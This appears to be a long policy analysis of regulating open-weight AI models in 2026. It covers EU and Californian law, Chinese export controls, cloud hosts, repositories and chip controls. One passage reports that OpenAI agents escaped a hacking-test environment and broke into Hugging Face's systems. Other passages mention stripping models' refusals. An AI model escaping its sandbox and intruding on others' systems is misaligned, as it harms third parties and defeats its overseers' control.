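On paper, the European Union's AI Act applies to Z.ai. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. The duties for such models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, less than four weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

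The Act places fewer obligations on developers of open models. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers, and foreign developers don't need a representative in Europe. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer loses the exemption and has to test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, just as the developer of a closed model does.

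The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

*training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

A model with 40 billion parameters in use would cross the line at about 42 trillion training tokens. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, an earlier model of similar size, which works out to about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Post-training counts too, so GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the line. The Commission can also designate a model below the line based on its abilities and reach. Post-training alone can double a model's exploitation score, which makes the amount of computing a poor guide to danger, so the Commission may need to use that power.

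GLM-5.3 may have lost the exemption anyway. The guidelines require a licence without significant restrictions on use, and the security review for large hosts is probably such a restriction. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such requirement.

A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, €15 million is more than a tenth of its 2025 revenue. A fine would be difficult to collect if Z.ai kept no money in Europe, though the company would have more reason to comply if it wanted European customers. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

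The Act places the developer's duties on few of the people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on those duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A lower threshold would burden thousands of harmless fine-tuners, and the regulator would still have to find anonymous uploaders.

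California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

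Z.ai seems to fall well outside SB 53. Its 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold for the stricter duties, and GLM-5.3 would have needed over 400 trillion training tokens to reach the computing threshold. The law is more likely to apply to a rich American publisher such as Meta. Even then, it mainly requires disclosure and doesn't let California stop a company from publishing weights because a test went badly.

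China's government is better placed to regulate Z.ai because it has jurisdiction over the company's offices. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which targeted foreigners' access to a hosted model.

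The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Unpublished weights would presumably need such a licence if they fell under one of the 23 entries. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Releases have continued, with Moonshot publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the proposal.

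The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. But an export office may care more about keeping valuable technology from competitors, and the two aims can conflict. The office could have more reason to hold back a harmless model with a clever new design than one that helps criminals.

### Testing, and the case of Hugging Face

In late July, while American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, Amodei published a statement of Anthropic's position. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open weights as a category and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He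 also wanted measures against chip sales to China and large-scale distillation.

Defenders of openness have a good example in Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said that the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

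The case shows that safeguards can keep a lawful user from getting help when it is urgently needed. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for their most capable cyber models, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply. It may also prefer not to send its security records to an outside company, especially the one whose agents broke in. It can run an open model entirely on its own machines.

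Still, Hugging Face needed a permissive model quickly, and a closed developer with a fast approval process could have supplied one. Hugging Face's business is also distributing open models, so it was always likely to describe the episode this way. And GLM-5.2 was useful partly because people could use it for security work without being vetted, which helps attackers just as much.

In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with the developers of open models, and DeepLearning.AI suspects in its newsletter that the alarm exceeds the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of any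 target on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent overall on that benchmark, compared with Kimi K3's 32.2, so Kimi K3's failures were already a weak reason to discount the threat.

Amodei doubts the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His strongest example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. By contrast, a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days. Hugging Face's experience is therefore decent evidence about hacking but almost none about pandemics, and a sensible test would set different limits for each.

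The same test may be harder for open models to pass. A closed developer whose model fails can add a classifier, restrict access and try again. If testers rightly assume that somebody will remove an open model's refusals, its developer may have to make the model less capable or not publish it. Amodei's proposal could therefore work like a ban on open weights above some level of ability, though it isn't itself a ban. That may be justified for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it would be much harder to justify for one whose hacking abilities attackers can already get by downloading another model.

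An American test also wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. A licensing step for open-source exports would give Chinese officials a convenient time to ask for test results. Z.ai has shown that a company can wait two weeks without giving up its launch, though a serious test of a model's worst uses might take longer.

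## Cloud hosts and model repositories: duties on those who run or distribute models

Z.ai and Moonshot are in Beijing, but many American businesses that use Chinese models pay American companies to run them. These hosts have offices and bank accounts in the United States, so the US government can impose duties on them, and in July 2026 it considered doing so.

### The ban that officials considered

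Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and that parts of it had tried something similar in 2025. That year the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Two security offices considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four plans, but some of those officials had since left.

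Hosting liability was already a year-old idea when K3 appeared. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) treats it as a plan from the previous year, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes it as revived. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, wrote in September that the administration was reportedly still weighing it.

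Officials talked publicly mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent, Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff also spent weeks privately debating how far to go, and the options included barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

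Most of the industry objected, many companies by signing the open letter that Nvidia and Microsoft promoted. An executive at Replit, which sells AI programming tools, told Forlini (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026) that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models might push prices down. Forlini doubts that the objections owe much to principle, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Replit needs cheap models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also host open models, so a duty on hosts would have applied to them. The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are less clear. The New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed a ban.

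The administration backed off gradually. Its voluntary framework for testing closed models, finished in early August, explicitly exempts open models once their developers release them. At the end of that month, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that a ban on Chinese models was still under consideration. By 18 November, officials were discussing a much milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, and had still not restricted any Chinese AI company, according to a Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

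Congress has gone further, but only for the government's own purchases. For example, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Even this control is patchy. In September, Reuters found a US government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

### Whom a ban would reach

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. It says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Banning those providers from hosting Qwen could end Airbnb's use of it within days. Airbnb's customer data wasn't going to Alibaba, so the ban would mainly reduce the company's dependence on a Chinese supplier and its exposure to any hidden flaw in the model. Those may be good reasons for a ban, but cutting off Airbnb would do little to prevent criminal misuse, because Airbnb was never likely to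 use Qwen for a cyberattack.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that a ban would hinder criminals too, because they have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or use a model on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. The article compares this with gun control, which works in many countries even though some criminals still get guns. The article is right that a ban would stop some careless or unskilled people, but weights are harder to control than guns because one surviving copy can supply everyone who wants it, whereas somebody has to make and smuggle every illegal gun.

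Sharma points out that a ban on downloading might also be unlawful. One likely obstacle is an exception in US sanctions law for "informational materials", which judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights qualify.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2, a model in the American programming tool Cursor, is built on a version of Kimi. A ban that covered such derivatives would reach many products with American names, but one that exempted them would let a host avoid the ban by fine-tuning Kimi a little and renaming it.

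K3's licence requires large hosts to have a commercial agreement with Moonshot, so sanctions that forbade such agreements would stop those hosts from lawfully selling access to K3. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no agreement, so sanctions on DeepSeek might barely affect the companies that host its models. Axios says an Entity List designation would also cut off American access. That seems too strong, since the list restricts what people may send to a company, and downloading a public file doesn't involve sending the company anything.

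The 2025 plan for hosting liability would probably have been a ban in effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host makes $2 million a year from Chinese models and sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $500 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so the host stops offering the models, however useful they are to its customers. A host can take reasonable precautions but can't guarantee the security of a model whose training it never saw. Hosts could much more easily accept liability that applied only when they skipped specified precautions.

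### Renting computers, serving models and distributing files

With a closed model, the developer usually controls the weights, the service and the updates. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights can divide this control among the developer, the repository, whoever fine-tunes the model and whoever builds a product with it. Cloud companies divide control further, because what a company knows about a customer's activity depends heavily on whether it rents them a computer or runs the model for them.

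| Business | What it can see | What it could check or report | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out computers | Customer, payments, chips used, hours, amount of network traffic | Identity and ownership, very large rentals, complaints about attacks from its machines | An account or a large rental |
| Serving an open-weight model | Customer, payments, every request and answer | Identity, repeated attempts to get dangerous help | An answer or an account |
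| Running a repository | Uploader, files, number of downloads | Who made a model and whether anyone tested it | An upload, or downloads from its own site |

One company can do more than one of these jobs. Amazon serves open-weight models and also rents out bare machines. If a customer installs K3 on a rented machine, Amazon knows how many chips the customer is using but normally doesn't see the prompts.

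A company that serves K3 has almost as much control over its own users as Anthropic has over Fable's. If someone finds a jailbreak, the host can put a classifier in front of the model the same day. But each host has to do this separately, and a customer who dislikes the filter can switch to another host of the same model. Because filters also annoy lawful customers, competition may favour the host with the weakest one. A common legal minimum would therefore make more difference here than for a closed model.

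### Know-your-customer rules

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of these know-your-customer rules for cloud computing. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. The department could also have restricted access for foreign users it linked to malicious activity.

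The proposal targeted foreign customers, but providers would have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department took comments until April 2024 but didn't finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the part about AI training. He left in place his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks.

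*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposed a broader scheme. Cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers told regulators and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting off service. The paper argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, using information they already had, such as how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected.

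This works well for training frontier models, because training on that scale is hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, California's threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $140 million. Few customers spend that much, so a provider could investigate each of them.

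Since 2024, strong open-weight models have made training less of an obstacle for someone who wants to do harm. GLM-5.2's files would fit on 24 H100s, which would take about $8,000 a week to rent at the same price. A provider may have thousands of customers spending that much on ordinary work. Further training, like Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3, is also cheaper than training from scratch. A scheme designed to detect only enormous training runs would therefore miss many of the uses that worry governments now.

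### Closing the rental gap

American lawmakers have since concentrated on a narrower problem, Chinese companies' ability to rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. It evidently hadn't closed the gap by late June, when two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, to do the same.

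The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains. Providers need a law for this because American privacy law limits what they may tell the government about their customers without a court order or an emergency. A voluntary system would help honest providers that notice possible misuse, but it would do little about providers that prefer not to look for it.

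In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, acting on its own, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting machines in third countries, according to BIS (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, so it still applies if a Chinese company rents through a Singapore subsidiary. Data centres that already serve such customers above the "significant" threshold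 have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

The rule requires a licence for the chips and treats the remote customer as a reason to require it. This avoids some of the legal problems with the Fable order, in which the department had to treat access to a running model as an export. But the rule doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States, so the bills in Congress would still matter for American data centres.

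The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.*

The limit applies to all such customers of a data centre combined, and linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

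A new rule will require data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to its text in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). They will have to keep checking, because the rule also covers machines that later start serving customers whose ownership brings them under it. A January 2026 rule had already required some recipients of advanced chips to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

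These duties are close to what Heim and his co-authors wanted, but they serve a different purpose. The rule would require a data centre to look very carefully at a Chinese car company that rents 1,000 chips, but not at a European criminal group that rents 24. It also deleted the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* had told cloud companies that a request from certain foreign customers for help training models in that category was a warning sign.

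### Two users of Kimi K3

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio uses K3 through an American host to summarise claims. The host has the company's address and payment details, and it can filter out requests for malware. If an employee keeps making such requests, the host can warn the company or close its account. The government can also order the host to withdraw K3, in which case the insurer will have to test another model.

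These duties would also catch some criminals, because hosted models are convenient and someone with a stolen credit card may not want to set up servers. A host that keeps records can help the police after an attack. The duties would still miss more determined people.

Suppose a ransomware group has downloaded K3 and removed its refusals. If the group owns its machines, no host can see its requests or close its account. If it rents machines abroad, the host may know only a false name and the number of chips rented. The November rule wouldn't apply unless the group counted as a company from one of the listed places, and even then its use would probably fall below the rule's limit. K3 has more than three times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but even four times as many chips as GLM-5.2 needs would be only about an eighth of that limit.

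The rental company might notice the group later, when victims complain about attacks from the company's network. It could then disconnect the machines and keep the evidence, as cloud companies already do with other hacking, but the group would still have the model.

Some people who run their own copies of a model use them in ways a government would want. Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which let its staff work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

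### What a repository could do

Hugging Face can refuse an upload, delete a model's page or require people to identify themselves before downloading. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or control other repositories, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users then re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

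Repositories currently have few duties specific to dangerous models. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users upload, though it is unclear how far this protection covers model weights. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to deal with notices of illegal content, but a model isn't illegal just because it is good at hacking. The EU AI Act places no general duty on repositories to test the models they distribute.

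Hugging Face holds more than two million models, many of them small variations on others, so it could not realistically test them all. It could check the few very large new models from well-known developers. A law might require a repository to hold such a model back until the developer files test results, or to stop distributing one that fails an official test. This would give an American test some effect on Z.ai, which wants developers abroad to find its models easily. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for a similar middle course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

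Repositories can do more by delaying a model than by deleting it later. A two-week delay before anyone has the model gives defenders two weeks to prepare, whereas deleting it two weeks after release mostly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet. If the developer uploads the model to ModelScope on the first day, even a perfect rule for Hugging Face may delay only the Americans who follow it. Repositories would also struggle to identify modified copies. Many models on Hugging Face have names indicating that their refusals have been removed, but anyone can upload such a model under an ordinary name.

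### Privacy, cost and stricter hosts

Checking the identity of customers who rent hundreds of chips seems reasonable, since the host normally signs a contract with them anyway. Checking everyone who rents a single chip would be a much bigger burden. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million customers, it would catch 90 malicious ones and flag nearly 10,000 innocent ones. Asking the flagged customers a question may do little damage, but closing their accounts could put some of them out of business.

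Hosts that serve models raise harder privacy questions, because their records can contain medical notes or a company's secret plans. Automatic filters with short storage periods would intrude less than permanent logs that the government can search. Strict logging might also defeat its purpose by driving away users who need privacy. A hospital that doesn't want anyone to keep its prompts can run the model itself, as Hugging Face did, and then no host can filter those prompts.

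The checks would cost small hosts more per customer than they would cost Amazon, since much of the cost of lawyers and software doesn't depend on the number of customers. A rule could exempt small rentals, but a criminal group could use the exemption too, or split its work among several accounts. Hosts would have to share information about customers to notice this, which would further reduce privacy.

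Customers can also switch providers. More than a third of spending on cloud infrastructure goes to companies other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and some of those companies are outside American jurisdiction. Ransomware groups already rent servers from hosts that ignore complaints. Forcing these groups to rely on such hosts might make their attacks slower and easier to block, which would be useful even if it stopped few attacks altogether.

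It would be worse if lawful customers left as well. If an American host rejected a Kenyan start-up because its ownership papers were too hard to check, the start-up could rent from a Chinese cloud company the same day and run the same model. The American host could no longer filter the start-up's requests, and the start-up's data would be on machines that the American government had been trying to keep people from using.

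## Chips: export controls and what they can reach

A Chinese cloud company that takes on such a customer needs chips to run the model, and American companies design the best ones. Since 2022 the US government has tried to use this advantage to limit how much computing power China can get.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Copying Kimi K3's weights costs almost nothing, and people in a hundred countries can use them at once. An AI chip has a serial number, often costs tens of thousands of dollars, and can be in only one place at a time. Additional chips have to come from a company that can make them.

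Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC's most advanced factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that can influence these companies can restrict access to chips without having to find millions of users.

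AI chips are also few enough that a register of them would be manageable, at least for chips whose owners report them honestly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, while Britain's vehicle register has more than 40 million entries.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they could both calculate and exchange data with other chips very fast. Fast exchange matters most for training. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department dropped the connection test and looked mainly at calculating power, which stopped those sales. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated slowly but had plenty of fast memory, so it was poor for training but fairly good for running finished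 models.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps on quantity, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Developers would need a licence to send many foreign companies the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one.

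The exemption made legal sense, because US export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can get, and licensing a public file wouldn't keep it from anybody. Oddly, though, a developer might have needed permission to send a powerful model's weights to one company in India, but could have published them for everyone, including the Chinese army, without permission. This problem was still theoretical in early 2025, when no published model had used that much computing power.

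In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The department didn't formally withdraw it until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that until then it was unclear whether some parts still applied.

### Today's rules and three bills in Congress

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 but allowed them that summer in return for a share of the revenue. It later moved to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip, with a 25 per cent tariff. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", because Congress was trying to tighten the controls while the president relaxed them.

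The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* against exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, because China's own chip makers couldn't supply that much computing power before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. Sales on that scale now look unlikely. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the US government still considers H200 licences case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available.

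Since 19 November, sellers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the government sees a higher risk of smuggling. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent company if the seller reports the sale. The rule also restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, unless the customer uses it for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products in an online shop. Because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, a data centre has to find out what its customer is using them for.

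Congress is close to adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. By Faisal's account, they would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
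- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, but none of the three bills is law yet.

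### Smuggling and location checks

Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang told the senators that, regretfully, he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

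Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export law and that the smuggling happened further along the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He had an obvious reason to place the smuggling there, but admitting that it happens was awkward for him, so that admission is fairly believable. He gave senators no good basis for estimating how many chips had reached China.

Huang's account of one customer suggests why counting is difficult. Nvidia tried to inspect chips it had supplied to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but the computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before being installed, and Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed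 on a no-sale list. Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

The Chip Security Act would let the department choose among several kinds of checks, including audits and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" audits. A data centre operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move chips beforehand. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

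A chip's location can be checked remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its owner could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive any sooner than that.

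The check has gaps. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, the government knows that it is missing but not where it is. Someone who extracted the secret key could have another computer in Singapore respond in its place. The check also can't tell whether a Chinese company is using a properly located chip over the internet. Scott said in his opening statement, printed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, that there were reports of such remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

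The industry disagrees about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Some form of tracking is evidently feasible, though it may be easier to fool than the bill's sponsors hope.

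### How far behind is Huawei?

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of Huawei's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. They then assumed Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

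Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated computing capacity roughly equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the range would be only about 12 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

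Seven per cent may still be enough to train a dangerous model. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million H100-hours, so

*69,000,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ 850 hours,*

or about five weeks. That assumes that Huawei's chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's, which they probably don't, and that nobody else needs the site. China's bigger problem is having enough chips to run many such experiments while also serving customers.

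The shortage is clearer from Huawei's total production than from one site. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as last year. Nvidia will ship about four times as many chips, each with almost seven times the computing power on average, so Huawei's output in computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. If it had to rely on Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

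DeepSeek is reportedly planning to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. That is about half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would give DeepSeek roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now. Other companies are also switching to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines in detail.

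### Training a model and running one

Controls that make training very hard may barely affect someone who only wants to run a finished model. The first thing that person needs is enough memory to hold the weights:

*memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, to save space.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold them |
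|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten H200s, so two ordinary servers |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One 16 GB consumer graphics card |

A typical server holds eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. That isn't enough to hold K3, but the smaller model fits in a gaming PC.

This calculation leaves out working memory, which holds data about the conversation so far and grows with the length of the text and the number of users. The 27-billion-parameter model leaves only 2.5 gigabytes free on a 16-gigabyte card, so long documents would need a bigger card. Some parts of a model may also need more than 4 bits per parameter. On the other hand, storing K3 at 3 bits per parameter would shrink it to 1,050 gigabytes, which would just fit on one server, though probably with some loss of quality. People can also keep part of a model in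 a computer's ordinary memory if they don't mind slower answers.

Training takes far more hardware than running a model because it involves far more calculations. Training GLM-5 took about 0.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Under the same assumptions as before, that is nearly 5 million hours of work for one H100. It would take about 20 days on 10,000 chips, but 23 years on the 24 chips that can hold the similar-sized GLM-5.2. Those 24 chips could start answering questions as soon as somebody had loaded the weights. A 2,000-token answer takes less than half a second of one chip's calculating time, although moving data in and out of memory makes it slower in practice.

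Export controls could therefore keep a group with 24 chips from making such a model, but not from using one that somebody else has published. They do limit large-scale use, because a company that serves millions of people, or an attacker who wants thousands of AI agents working at once, needs a lot of chips.

### Do chip controls slow dangerous open models?

The best argument for chip controls is that they limit training. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. With fewer chips, these companies can try fewer ideas and may take longer to match a closed model's dangerous abilities. A delay of even three months could give software companies time to fix flaws.

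It is hard to tell how much delay the controls have caused. Open models have mostly stayed within several months of closed ones since 2024, but without the controls they might have been closer, or even ahead. Chinese developers are clearly at some disadvantage when they use domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But it says they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they have to.

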